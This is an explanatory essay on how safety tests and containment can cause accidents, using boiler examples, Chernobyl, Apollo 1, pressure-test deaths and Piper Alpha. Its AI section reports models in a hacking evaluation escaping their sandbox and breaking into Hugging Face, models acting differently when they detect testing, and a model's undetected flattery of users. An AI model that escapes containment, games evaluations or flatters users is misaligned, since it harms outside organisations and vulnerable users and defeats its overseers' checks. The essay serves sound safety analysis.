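# Whether safety testing and containment procedures can themselves create hazards

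## What it means for a test or a barrier to create a hazard

Engineers test dangerous equipment and build barriers around it to make accidents rarer or less severe, but both practices have also caused accidents. In 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded while its operators were running a safety test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI models undergoing a test of their hacking ability got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chemical plants and biological laboratories have also had test accidents. Such cases show that some tests have hurt people, but it is much harder to show that people would have been safer overall with less testing. Doing so first requires settling what it means for a test to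 cause harm.

### Hazards, risks and protections

A hazard is a condition or thing that can cause harm, whether or not it ever does. The IEC, which writes international standards for electrical equipment, calls it a "potential source of harm". Electropedia (2013), the IEC's online vocabulary, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm, so a tank of chlorine behind thick walls can be a large hazard but a small risk. The OPSS, Britain's product-safety regulator, defines harm broadly to include damage to property and the environment, economic loss, and the failure to deliver a benefit. By that standard, cancelling a test can also do harm if it delays a useful medicine.

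On these definitions, a test can create a hazard without hurting anyone. A technician who closes a relief valve for a test and forgets to reopen it has created a hazard, even if a colleague notices that evening.

A test is a procedure that produces evidence about something under specified conditions. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) distinguishes it from evaluation, the judgement people reach by comparing the evidence with set criteria. AI developers commonly use "evaluation" for the whole process. Containment means the barriers and procedures meant to keep something dangerous from reaching people or outside systems. A safeguard is any protective measure, including containment, such as a laboratory airlock, and other measures, such as vaccinating the staff.

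### One boiler, four cases

An inspector might test a laundry's steam boiler, which runs at 10 bar (about ten times atmospheric pressure), by filling it with cold water and pumping it up to 15 bar to see whether it holds. If something then goes wrong, the usual way to find out whether the test was to blame is to ask a counterfactual question: would the harm have occurred without the test?

Suppose a boiler is sound and would have run for another twenty years. During a pressure test, the inspector's gauge reads low, so the pump overshoots to 40 bar, and the shell bursts and injures a fitter. This is a test-induced incident, meaning harm or a near miss that would not have occurred without the test.

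Now suppose the boiler had a crack that would have burst it in January, with the laundry full of people. The test makes it burst in September instead, in an empty room. The test has exposed a fault that was already present, a test-revealed flaw, and destroyed only a boiler that was going to fail anyway. If the burst injures a fitter standing beside the boiler, the test has both revealed a flaw and created a hazard, because the crack was already there but the injury would not have occurred without the test.

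The cracked boiler might also pass the test at 15 bar. The owner receives a certificate and cancels the yearly inspection that would have found the crack, and the boiler bursts in January. The test contributed to the harm through false assurance, the unwarranted confidence that can follow a passed test. If the owner had never planned to inspect the boiler, the test would have been useless but would not have contributed to the harm.

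Finally, a corroded gas pipe in the next room might catch fire while the inspector is pumping. The fire would have started that afternoon anyway, so the test only coincides with it.

Accident investigators ask the same question in terms of probability. The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, used by Australia's transport accident investigators, defines a contributing factor as an event or condition without which the accident would probably not have happened, or would probably have been less serious. "Probably" means a likelihood of 66% or more. The test did not start the gas fire, but if the fitter was in the building only because of the test, the test made the accident more serious by exposing the fitter to burns. The ATSB separately classifies factors that increased risk without meeting this standard, including some whose influence the evidence could not settle. The ERA's *Causal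 Factor* entry, which European railway investigators use, defines a causal factor as one whose removal would have prevented the event "in all likelihood".

David Lewis built a theory of causation on this question in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, he later revised the theory fairly radically in response to doubts about pre-emption, which occurs when one cause produces an effect before another that would have produced the same effect. In the cracked boiler example, the September burst pre-empted the January one. Without the test, a burst would still have occurred, but this fitter would not have been injured in September. The question therefore has to specify a particular harm and what people would have done instead of testing, because the verdict on the cancelled inspection depends entirely on that alternative.

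The same question applies to barriers. Suppose the laundry surrounds its boiler with a steel screen to catch fragments. If the screen hides a leaking joint that the staff would otherwise have spotted, and the leak scalds someone, the scald would not have occurred without the screen. If the boiler bursts and a fragment goes through the screen, the screen was inadequate, but it did not create the hazard.

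### Why a test adds some risk

Behind the individual accidents lies a general argument, which runs as follows.

1. To study a danger, investigators need the danger itself, or the conditions that produce it, to be present.
2. An informative test has to come close to real conditions, or remove protections that would otherwise mask the result.
3. Test equipment can fail, and people can make mistakes in test procedures.
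4. So a test adds some risk that would be absent if nobody ran it.

The premises hold to different degrees in different fields. Engineers can learn a good deal from calculations and drawings without creating any danger. The boiler inspector uses cold water instead of steam because water strains the metal about as much but stores far less energy, so the test gives realistic evidence with less danger to people. Some dangers have no safer substitute. The conclusion also depends on what the test is compared with. Pumping a boiler to 15 bar is riskier than leaving it cold and empty, but it may well be safer than lighting the burner without testing the boiler first.

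The argument supports the conclusion that some tests cause harm, but not the stronger one people sometimes draw, that testing makes things worse overall. Suppose ten of a thousand boilers have dangerous cracks. Without testing, all ten burst in service and injure two people each, twenty in total. Testing all thousand finds eight of the ten cracked boilers. The two it misses still injure four people, and the pumps and hoses used in the tests injure three fitters. Those three injuries would not have happened without testing, but testing still reduces the total from twenty to seven.

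If the factory improves until only one boiler in a thousand has a crack, the expected number of injuries is two without testing and 3.4 with it, because the fitters still suffer three injuries and the test still misses one crack in five. The strong conclusion is now true, even though the test is as good as before. With these figures, testing does net harm once fewer than about two boilers in a thousand have cracks.

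A list of test accidents, however long, therefore cannot establish the strong conclusion. Establishing it also requires an estimate of the accidents that testing prevented, which accident reports do not record.

### How the argument applies to AI

An AI model is a computer program, usually produced by learning from large amounts of data, that turns inputs such as a typed question into outputs such as text or code. The products people use combine a model with other components, such as content filters. An AI agent is a model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a command line or a browser. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that agents may hand tasks to other agents and work with little or no human oversight.

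A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as attack computer systems. One common form is the capture-the-flag task, borrowed from the training of human security staff, in which the model tries to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The model normally works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where its actions should have no outside effect. OpenAI uses virtual computers in the cloud as sandboxes, and they carry out whatever the model tries to do, including editing a slide presentation.

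In many of these evaluations, testers switch off the public product's filters and monitors to measure the model's full ability. In a statement about tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) gave this reason for lowering protections in some cybersecurity evaluations, and stressed that models do not ordinarily behave in public use as they do in these tests.

The argument for testing in this way is that flaws might otherwise be missed. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that the worst behaviour testers observe is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. They cite OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-4o in April 2025, which reportedly failed to detect the model's excessive flattery. The model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Some recent models also detect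 that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. To get closer to a model's worst possible behaviour, evaluators remove its trained refusals, give it tools, or make small changes to its internal workings. These methods reduce the chance of false assurance but can also make an accident during the test more likely or more serious, just as raising the pressure in a boiler test finds more cracks but bursts more boilers.

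Lu observes that conventional software does not normally respond to a failed test by redesigning its own strategy and trying again; a developer changes it and runs another test. An agent can plan again, switch tools or look elsewhere within a single run, and testers have usually told it what outcome to reach but not how. If the intended route does not work, a way out of the sandbox may become useful for the task. In trying to finish, an agent may therefore find a containment weakness that could go undisturbed for years around a passive object such as a boiler. The resulting harm can fall on organisations that do not train, test or host the model.

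### An early list of hazards

Researchers raised the problem well before the incidents of 2026. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) mainly argued that developers must test their models for dangerous capabilities and for the tendency to use them, but it also named four hazards of conducting and reporting such tests. Its authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes.

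- **Advancing and proliferating dangerous capabilities.** Published results might show that a new kind of attack is possible and so attract investment in it. Other developers could train their own models on the test questions, and bad actors could copy the methods that evaluators use to draw out a dangerous ability. Deliberately training a dangerous model for research carries its own risk, which the authors compared with "gain-of-function" work in virology, where scientists give a virus new properties in order to study them.
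- **Competitive pressures.** A company that learns from a rival's results that it is falling behind may rush its own release and spend less time on safety.
- **Superficial improvements to model safety.** If developers train models to pass a known test, by accident or to get through an audit, the test stops indicating risk. The authors' comparison was the Volkswagen emissions scandal.
- **Harms during the course of evaluation.** Tests often expose a model to the outside world.

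The dangers of spreading capabilities and competition arise from what people do with the results, and would remain even if every test ran as planned. Training to the test leads to false assurance. The broader worry about false assurance is that too much faith in evaluations would lead companies to release risky models. Oddly, the paper lists this as a limitation of evaluation rather than a hazard.

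Of the four, Shevlane and colleagues wrote least about harm during the test itself. They gave one minor real example, in which evaluators testing OpenAI's GPT-4 had used it to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. They also imagined a far more serious case, in which a badly managed test of whether a model could spread copies of itself might end with the model doing so. They advised evaluators to set up safety protocols "where necessary".

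The break-in at Hugging Face three years later was much more serious than a misleading message but much less serious than a model loose on the internet. It established the weak conclusion for AI evaluations, but evidence for the strong one is thin. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of early incident records from OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, found that the records establish neither a common causal mechanism nor a rate at which such incidents recur. Without a rate, there is no way to compare the harm that evaluations cause with the harm they prevent.

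## Tests run with protections switched off

Some tests have to create the abnormal conditions that trigger protective devices. The laundry's boiler would have a relief valve that opens a little above 10 bar, so somebody must block the valve before an inspector can pump the boiler up to 15 bar. A hospital has to cut off the mains to test its emergency generator. Sometimes the protection would hide the test's result, as an AI product's filters can. Operators may also disconnect a device that the test could set off needlessly.

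These are sensible reasons, but the danger remains while the device is off, and the test may make an accident more likely. The people nearby then depend on the remaining protections, and at Chernobyl the most important of these was defective.

### The turbine test at Chernobyl

A nuclear reactor needs cooling water even after its chain reaction stops, because the fuel keeps giving off heat. The pumps run on electricity, so designers have to plan for a total loss of power. At Chernobyl, the designers planned to use the turbine, whose heavy rotor keeps spinning for a while after the steam supply stops. As the rotor slows down, the generator attached to it can power some of the pumps.

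The main international account of what happened when the plant tried this is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. It includes the findings of a Soviet state commission that reinvestigated the accident. The commission pointed out that the plant had brought its Unit 4 reactor into service in December 1983 without testing the turbine arrangement, although such a test should have been part of the preparations for startup.

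Engineers had tried the idea at Unit 3 in 1982 and found that the slowing generator could not supply suitable current for long enough. They improved its regulating equipment and ran more tests in 1984 and 1985. None of these tests ended in an accident. The 1986 programme was much like the 1985 one, with the slowing turbine driving four of the reactor's eight main pumps instead of the two it had driven in 1982 and 1984.

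The crew at Chernobyl began reducing Unit 4's power early on 25 April 1986, the day the reactor was due to shut down for maintenance. At 14:00 they closed the valves of the emergency core cooling system, which would have injected water if a cooling pipe had broken. The test programme required this so that the system would not force water into the circuit, and the chief engineer had approved it. Then the controller of the Kiev power grid asked the plant to postpone the test. The reactor kept running at about half power until 23:10, and the emergency cooling stayed disconnected until the explosion, about eleven hours after the crew closed the valves.

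INSAG concluded that disconnecting Chernobyl's emergency core cooling system had no effect on the accident, and the instruments recorded no signal that would have started the system. It is less clear whether disconnecting it broke the rules. INSAG understood that the chief engineer could permit it. The commission counted it as a violation of the operating procedures, although another plant document gave the chief engineer that power. INSAG still objected to running a reactor for hours without a vital safety system during a delay that was not part of the test.

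Meanwhile, another safety margin, the "operating reactivity margin", was changing. Operators control the chain reaction with rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep it going. The margin is the absorbing power the rods still have in the core, expressed as an equivalent number of rods. The plant's rules required 26 to 30 in steady running at full power and an immediate shutdown at 15. After a power reduction, xenon, a gas that also absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel. Operators pull out rods to compensate, which reduces the margin.

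| Time | Event | Margin, in rods |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Power reduction begins | 31 |
| 07:10 | Reactor at about 1,500 MW of heat, against 3,200 MW at full power | 13.2 |
| 15:20 | Reactor still near half power, test postponed | 16.8 |
| 23:10 | Power reduction resumes | 26 |
| 26 April, 00:28 | Power falls from about 500 MW to 30 MW | not recorded |
| 01:03 | Crew steadies the power at 200 MW | not recorded |
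| 01:22:30 | Last full set of readings before the test | 8 (calculated afterwards) |

The morning margin of 13.2 was already below the limit, though an operator noted in the log that the computer had left twelve rods out of its calculation. INSAG attributed the trouble that night to both the long period at half power and the later fall to very low power. The later fall seems to have mattered more, because the margin had recovered to 26 by the time the power reduction resumed.

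The programme called for the test to start at 700 MW. At 00:28, while an operator was switching between two automatic control systems, the power fell sharply to 30 MW. The commission could not establish why. The crew pulled out more control rods to raise the power but reached only 200 MW, and decided to run the test there. No rule forbade operating at such low power, and the commission declined to blame them. INSAG was more critical because the crew had changed the test on the spot instead of stopping to find out why the reactor was not behaving as planned.

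The crew made other changes to the protections that night. At 00:43 they blocked a trip that would have automatically shut the reactor down once both turbines were off, which the procedures allowed at low load. One turbine had been off since the early afternoon, and the crew wanted to take the other off the grid to measure its vibration, although this measurement was not in the programme. They also breached the procedures by leaving a low-water trip at a setting that would make it act later than it should have, although it still worked.

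The commission found that none of the blocked or altered protections caused the Chernobyl accident or made it worse. That makes the European Nuclear Society's summary doubtful, because it attributes the accident to the crew switching off safety systems to carry out a test, although it has the sequence of events right. INSAG originally believed that the turbine trip would have saved the reactor. By 1992 it thought the trip might well have destroyed the reactor about half a minute sooner, because it would have sent the same rods into the core.

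### Why the emergency shutdown added power

Most of the reactor's control rods had an upper section that absorbed neutrons and a lower section of graphite, with a gap between them. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the channel. The chain reaction there grew stronger because water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. INSAG called this effect a "positive scram" (a scram is an emergency shutdown).

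If enough rods had already been partly inserted, their absorbing sections would have outweighed the effect. According to calculations made after the accident and cited by the commission, an emergency shutdown with a margin of about 30 rods slowed the reaction strongly from the start. With 15 rods it did little in the first six seconds, and with 7 it made the reaction stronger for the first eight seconds. The test began with a margin of about 8 rods. The control rods were also slow, taking 18 seconds to insert fully.

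Boiling in the core also increased the reactor's power. In this design, graphite slows the neutrons enough to sustain the reaction, and the cooling water mostly absorbs them. When water boils away, fewer neutrons are absorbed, so the power rises and more water boils. The effect was especially strong that night because so few rods were in the core and, according to INSAG, the water entering it was already close to boiling.

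At 01:23:04 the crew shut off the steam to the turbine. Over the next 36 seconds the pumps slowed and the flow of water fell by 10 to 15%, but the reactor's power did not rise and nothing required the crew to intervene. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish. Three seconds later the power had passed 530 MW and was still climbing, and six seconds after that an alarm signalled a burst fuel channel. The space around the core could withstand the steam from only two burst channels. If more burst, the steam could lift the 2,000-tonne cover plate, tear open the remaining channels and jam the control rods partway down.

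Some of this reconstruction is still uncertain. INSAG accepted that nobody knew for certain what had started the surge, but judged that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor". Three Soviet computer models all showed power rising after the rods began to move, but their estimates of the peak ranged from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting level, and none reproduced the alarms at three seconds. Anatoly Dyatlov (1995), in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, rejected the claim that a high coolant flow had made the water at the bottom of the core boil. Dyatlov had a personal stake in the answer because he had gone to prison for overseeing the test, but as the plant's former deputy chief engineer he also knew the reactor well.

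### The test as cause and as occasion

Within months of the accident, INSAG had published an earlier account, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1. It relied on what Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that August. In *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy blamed the disaster mainly on an extremely improbable series of violations by the staff. The Soviet experts did not mention the fault in the rods.

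The designers already knew about that fault, which engineers had found in late 1983 while starting up Unit 4 itself and another reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief design organisation told the other plants that it would limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but the operating instructions never included the limit. The Chernobyl crew thought the reactivity margin was for keeping power evenly spread through the core. Nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it. They also could not check it easily, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

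In 1992 the IAEA's advisers shifted much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design and the Soviet system of safety regulation. They withdrew the claim that running below 700 MW had been forbidden, and accepted that blocking the turbine trip had been permissible. They still criticized the operators, calling the failure to correct the rods "reprehensible" and saying that the unapproved changes to the test were made "most reprehensibly".

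The revision makes it hard to call the test simply the cause. The commission described how the reactor could reach the same state in ordinary operation. If a fault at full power made the reactor drop automatically to 200 or 300 MW, the margin could fall below 15 rods within about an hour, and an attempt to shut down could then destroy the reactor with no test in progress. INSAG also thought that a failed pump or a broken fuel channel could have set off much the same accident.

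Even so, the explosion on 26 April was a test-induced incident. Without the test, the crew would very likely have completed the planned maintenance shutdown and had no reason to hold the reactor at 200 MW with nearly all its rods raised. Like the crack in the laundry's boiler, the flaw existed before the test and would have remained if nothing had gone wrong that night, but in this case the designers had already found it. The operators and the rest of the world learned of the flaw because of the test, while the people who could have fixed it learned little from the explosion that they had not known since 1983.

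### The Apollo 1 launch rehearsal

On 27 January 1967, astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee climbed into an Apollo command module on top of an unfuelled rocket at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida to rehearse the launch of the mission now known as Apollo 1. According to NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board*, named after the mission's original number, this "plugs-out" test was meant to put the spacecraft as close to its flight condition as practical. The crew would go through a shortened countdown, and technicians would then disconnect the spacecraft from its ground equipment for a simulated flight. For realism, the astronauts were also sealed behind three hatches in a cabin full of pure oxygen.

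NASA routinely classed a test as hazardous if it involved a fuelled vehicle, certain propellants, very cold liquids, high-pressure tanks, live explosives or an altitude chamber, which simulates the thin air at high altitude. The plugs-out test involved none of these, and everyone considered it safe. The previous September, the astronauts had asked to practise an emergency escape because the later countdown rehearsal would use a fuelled rocket and was classed as hazardous. Planners scheduled the practice for the end of the plugs-out test.

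The cabin held oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above ordinary air pressure. Because air is only about a fifth oxygen, a litre of the cabin's atmosphere held more than five times as much oxygen as a litre of air. NASA had chosen Teflon insulation for the wiring because it resisted fire well. In pure oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch, an overloaded wire could melt completely without starting a sustained fire. But Teflon was easy to scrape or pierce, and at 16.5 pounds per square inch, sparks from a damaged wire could ignite material several inches away.

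The astronauts had been aboard for about five and a half hours, and the countdown was on hold because of a communications fault, when the spacecraft's electrical supply flickered. Ten seconds later, at 6:31 in the evening, the crew reported a fire. Flames spread along nylon nets installed to keep dropped objects out of the equipment. The inner hatch opened inwards, so even slightly higher pressure inside held it shut. Flames probably blocked the way to the valve that could vent the cabin, and opening it would have delayed the cabin's rupture by less than a second.

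The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the first report of fire. By then the pressure had reached at least 29 pounds per square inch, and about ten seconds later the atmosphere inside was lethal. Technicians tried to reach the crew through dense smoke, some wearing masks designed for toxic gas rather than smoke, and took about five minutes to open all three hatches. The astronauts had died of asphyxia from toxic gases, and burns contributed to their deaths.

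The Review Board never identified the source of the fire with certainty, but thought it was most likely an electric arc in the wiring. It found that the test conditions had been "extremely hazardous" and that the organisations responsible had failed to recognise this. They had no procedure for a fire inside the cabin, and no fire, rescue or medical teams were standing by. NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968), an extract from a Senate committee's report, confirms that neither NASA nor its contractor had seen the danger beforehand. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a copy of NASA's history of the launch site, the space centre's safety office regarded this as the investigation's key finding.

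The Board called for strict limits on flammable material in the cabin and an easier way out, but it did not tell NASA simply to give up pure oxygen. Adding nitrogen or helium would have made fire much less likely. However, the equipment for keeping such a mixture correct was not yet reliable, and a failure in flight could have endangered the crew in a different way.

### How dangerous tests came to look safe

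In both tests, people gave up protection for a stated reason. At Chernobyl, they took working equipment out of service because the test programme or the reactor's low power seemed to require it. On the launch pad, the hatches were sealed to make the test realistic, and rescue teams were absent because the test had not been rated hazardous. A mistaken rating can therefore leave a test without protections even though nobody decided to remove them.

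Both tests also departed from their plans, though this mattered far more at Chernobyl. The commission thought the accident might not have happened at the planned 700 MW, although nobody had done the calculations to confirm it. At the Kennedy Space Center, NASA issued 209 pages of revised procedure the evening before the rehearsal and four more pages about two hours after it had begun. Staff went ahead on an oral agreement without completing and signing the required list of preconditions. The Board concluded that the late revisions did not contribute to the fire, though they left people too little time to learn the procedure. The cabin would have been dangerous even if everyone had followed the plan.

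NASA's hazard categories covered familiar dangers such as fuel and explosives, and staff treated the absence of those dangers as evidence that a test was safe. Nobody seems to have started from the actual conditions in the module, where three people were behind a hatch they could not open quickly, surrounded by flammable material, live wiring and pure oxygen. The ratings were also inconsistent. NASA had already filled the same module with pure oxygen at above normal air pressure during tests in an altitude chamber, and those tests were rated hazardous because of the chamber. The test on the launch pad also used pure oxygen but was not rated hazardous.

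The Soviet commission made a related criticism of the turbine test. It thought the run-down should not have been regarded as purely electrical, because it changed the power supply to essential equipment and required interference with the reactor's protections. The commission believed that the plant should have needed approval from the reactor's designers and the regulator, but the rules did not require it to ask them. Low power turned out to be the most dangerous condition for this design, and the designers had not analysed how the reactor behaved at low power. It probably made the test seem safer, though, because a reactor at 200 MW produces about a sixteenth of its full heat.

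Earlier runs could easily have strengthened that confidence. Before the fire, the Apollo module had spent 6 hours and 15 minutes filled with pure oxygen at higher than normal air pressure, about two and a half times as long as on the day of the accident. This is weak evidence of safety, because even if a wiring fault started a fire once every twenty hours on average, there would be a 73% chance of getting through those six hours without a fire. The three earlier turbine tests at Chernobyl are weaker evidence still, because a run that ended safely with enough control rods inserted could not show what the shutdown button would do with nearly all of them out.

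## Pressure tests and safety-valve checks in chemical and oil plants

NASA's staff thought the launch rehearsal was safe because it fell outside their categories of hazardous test. Engineers can judge the danger of a pressure test more reliably by calculating beforehand how much energy the vessel would release if it burst. That energy depends heavily on whether they fill the vessel with water or gas.

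Plants test vessels above their working pressure to gain a safety margin. A boiler that survives a test at its working pressure of 10 bar may still have a crack almost large enough to burst it. At 15 bar, smaller cracks would burst it too, so any crack left after a successful test has to grow before it becomes dangerous in service. SLAC, a physics laboratory in California, tests new pressure vessels at 1.3 times their maximum working pressure with water, but only 1.1 times with gas. The lower pressure reduces the danger of a gas test but also leaves a smaller margin.

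### The energy in a cubic metre

Suppose a vessel of one cubic metre holds air at 10 bar above atmospheric pressure. If it bursts, the air expands too quickly to take in heat, and pushes on everything around it until its pressure has fallen to that of the atmosphere. The energy released is:

E = (P₁V / (γ − 1)) × [1 − (P₀/P₁)^((γ − 1)/γ)]

Here E is the energy in joules and V is the volume in cubic metres. P₁ is the absolute pressure in the vessel, about 1.1 million pascals (10 bar plus atmospheric pressure), and P₀ is atmospheric pressure, about 101,000 pascals. γ is the ratio of the gas's heat capacity at constant pressure to that at constant volume, which is 1.4 for air. The first part of the formula comes to 2.75 million joules and the square bracket to 0.495, so the air would release about 1.4 million joules (1.4 MJ).

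The same formula appears in *Stored Energy Calculations for Pneumatic Pressure Test* (2008), part of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' (ASME) standard PCC-2. ASME counts 4.27 MJ as a kilogram of TNT, so the vessel's stored energy is equivalent to about 0.3 kg of TNT.

Water hardly compresses, so it stores far less:

E = P²V / (2K)

P is now the pressure above atmospheric, one million pascals (10 bar), and K is water's bulk modulus, a measure of its resistance to compression, about 2.2 billion pascals. At this pressure, a cubic metre of water shrinks by a fraction P/K, or roughly half a litre. When the vessel splits, the water expands by the same amount while its pressure falls from P to zero, averaging half of P. This releases about 230 joules, a six-thousandth of the energy in the air. Neither calculation includes the energy in the stretched steel, which is the same in both cases.

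The table below includes everyday figures for comparison from NIST's *NCNR Pressure Vessel Stored Energy Limit Calculation*, which a US neutron research centre uses to decide which experiments need a safety review.

| Object | Stored energy |
|---|---|
| 1 m³ of water at 10 bar | 230 J |
| Party balloon | 350 J |
| Car tyre | 6,900 J |
| 1 m³ vessel of water at 10 bar, with 10 litres of compressed air trapped inside | about 14,000 J |
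| Compressed-gas cylinder | 1.33 MJ |
| 1 m³ of air at 10 bar | 1.36 MJ |

Even a small pocket of air removes much of water's safety advantage, so crews have to vent the air before raising the pressure. In 1991, workers testing a steam superheater with water in the United States raised the pressure to about 2,150 pounds per square inch (148 bar) to locate a leak. Expanding air blew a cap off the pipe and killed one of them, according to *One employee killed, another injured by explosion*, a record kept by OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator. Water tests can also kill without such an explosion. OSHA's *Employee struck and killed by projectile* describes a 1990 test in which a plug shot out of a vessel and went through a worker's hard hat.

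### Fatal tests and safe distances

In July 2009, an explosion killed one worker and critically injured three others at a site in Raleigh, Mississippi, where crews were building a metering station for the Midcontinent Express gas pipeline. OSHA (2010) cited three companies and proposed penalties of $189,400. Its area director said the companies could have avoided the accident by following government and industry standards for pressure tests.

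The workers were using nitrogen to check the new equipment for leaks and had found many. According to SAFTENG's *OSHA cites employer for doing pneumatic pressure testing rather than hydrostatic pressure*, an account on a process-safety website, the pressure reached the required 2,225 pounds per square inch (153 bar) at about 3:25 p.m. Five minutes later it had dropped slightly. One worker had just handed over the test controls and was walking away when the door of a pressure vessel blew off.

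At that pressure, each cubic metre of nitrogen stored roughly 29 MJ of energy, equivalent to 7 kg of TNT and about 550 times what the same volume of water would have stored. The door might still have failed in a water test, but the failure would have released far less energy.

Distance can protect people when the vessel fails anyway. In its 2008 edition, ASME required everyone to stay at least 30 metres from a gas test, or further if this formula gave a larger answer:

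R = 20 × (TNT)^(1/3)

R is the distance in metres and TNT is the equivalent mass in kilograms. For the cubic metre of air at 10 bar, the formula gives 14 metres, so the 30-metre minimum applies. For a cubic metre of nitrogen at the Mississippi pressure, it gives 38 metres. The factor of 20 corresponds to breaking windows. ASME uses factors of 12 for burst eardrums, 6 for lung damage and 2 for death, which give distances of about 8, 4 and 1.4 metres in the 10-bar example.

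These figures are rough. For a gas cylinder with almost the same energy as the 10-bar vessel, NIST puts the safe distance for eardrums at about 2 metres, a quarter of ASME's figure. Both estimates cover only the blast, and flying metal can travel much further.

In British Columbia, the regulator requires pressure tests to use water unless that is impracticable, for instance because the vessel's supports could not carry the weight or the process cannot tolerate traces of water. Technical Safety BC's *Pneumatic testing procedures* also requires a review of the hazards before any gas test. If the stored energy exceeds 1.677 MJ, a professional engineer must approve a procedure specific to that test, and the regulator must accept it before work starts. Everyone on site must have the authority to stop the test. WorkSafe Victoria's *Safe pressure testing of pipes* is stricter about water and sewer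 pipes in Australia, where a 70 kg cap blew off during an air test and killed a worker. Under its guidance, crews that cannot reasonably use water should normally keep the air pressure below half a bar.

Leaks seem particularly dangerous during pressure tests, because they give workers a reason both to raise the pressure and to stand close by. At a New Jersey foundry in January 2008, two workers were testing a new gasket on the hatch of a pressure vessel. One operated the controls while the other stood in front of the hatch and listened. At about 80 pounds per square inch they heard a hiss. NJ FACE's *A 60-Year-Old Hispanic Maintenance Worker Killed when a Pressure Vessel Exploded* (2009), a report by state investigators, says that their first reaction was to shut down. They then raised the pressure to try to force the gasket into place, which had worked before. At about 112 pounds per square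 inch, 12 above the vessel's limit, the hatch flew off, killed the listener and landed about 11 metres away.

Technical Safety BC's rules require crews to empty a leaking system before correcting the fault, which would have interrupted this sequence. The vessel's hatch fastenings had already cracked repeatedly, an uncertified worker had repaired them, and aluminium residue had clogged the relief valve. The vessel might well have burst later in ordinary use, but the test put a worker directly in front of the hatch.

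### The relief valve at Piper Alpha

A relief valve can sit unused for years, so workers have to check that it still opens. This usually means removing it, which leaves a hole in the pipework until someone puts it back.

Occidental operated Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. Two pumps, A and B, injected condensate, a liquid that was mostly propane, into the oil leaving the platform. One pump ran while the other stood by. On 6 July 1988 the crew shut down pump A for maintenance and used the shutdown to check its relief valve, the last on the platform still awaiting recertification. *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) explains that technicians removed the valve in the early afternoon. It passed, but they ran out of time to refit it that day. A metal cover (a blind flange) almost certainly closed the open pipe in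 the meantime.

At about 21:45 pump B stopped, and the operators could not restart it. They knew that pump A was out of service but that work on the pump itself had not begun. Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, think it was reasonable for the operators to consider using it. They could not see from the pump that a valve was missing, because the valve belonged one floor up and about 15 metres away. When they tried to bring pump A back into service, condensate probably leaked from the loose cover. It exploded at about 22:00.

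Most of the evidence sank with the platform, so this account is an inference. Sylvester-Evans, whose firm investigated the disaster for the Crown, describes a rival theory that ice-like deposits blocked pump B and led to a leak there. The Crown thought this was technically possible but that the survivors' evidence pointed against it. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the missing valve on pump A was the most likely explanation.

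If so, the explosion was test-induced, since the operators could have restarted pump A safely with its valve in place. The valve check went well, but the temporary cover was dangerous because nobody had tested it for leaks. A leak test could have prevented the explosion.

### How a small leak killed 167 people

The inquiry thought that as little as 30 kg of condensate had escaped. That was enough for a serious explosion, but the later fires did far more damage. JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the contents of the high-pressure pipelines connected to the platform.

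Occidental had added gas-processing equipment to what was originally an oil platform, placing it beside the control room and below the living quarters. The walls between these areas could resist fire for hours but were not designed to withstand an explosion. The blast broke through them, ruptured oil pipes and cut off communications. Two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, kept pumping oil into a shared pipeline for between 40 minutes and an hour. Some of the oil flowed back to Piper Alpha, where it fed a fire beneath the gas pipelines. At 22:20 the gas pipeline from Tartan burst, at first releasing about 3 tonnes a second. It held around 450 tonnes of gas, some 15,000 times the mass of the original leak.

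Piper Alpha's fire pumps could have started automatically, but staff had switched them to manual to avoid sucking in divers working below. Smoke and flames kept everyone from reaching the controls. Macleod and Richardson think that water might have cooled the pipelines and at least delayed their failure. The benefit might have been limited, though. *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of the inquiry published by CCPS, an American chemical-safety organisation, says that tests two months earlier had found about half the sprinkler heads in the worst-affected area blocked. The company was already behind schedule in fixing the problem.

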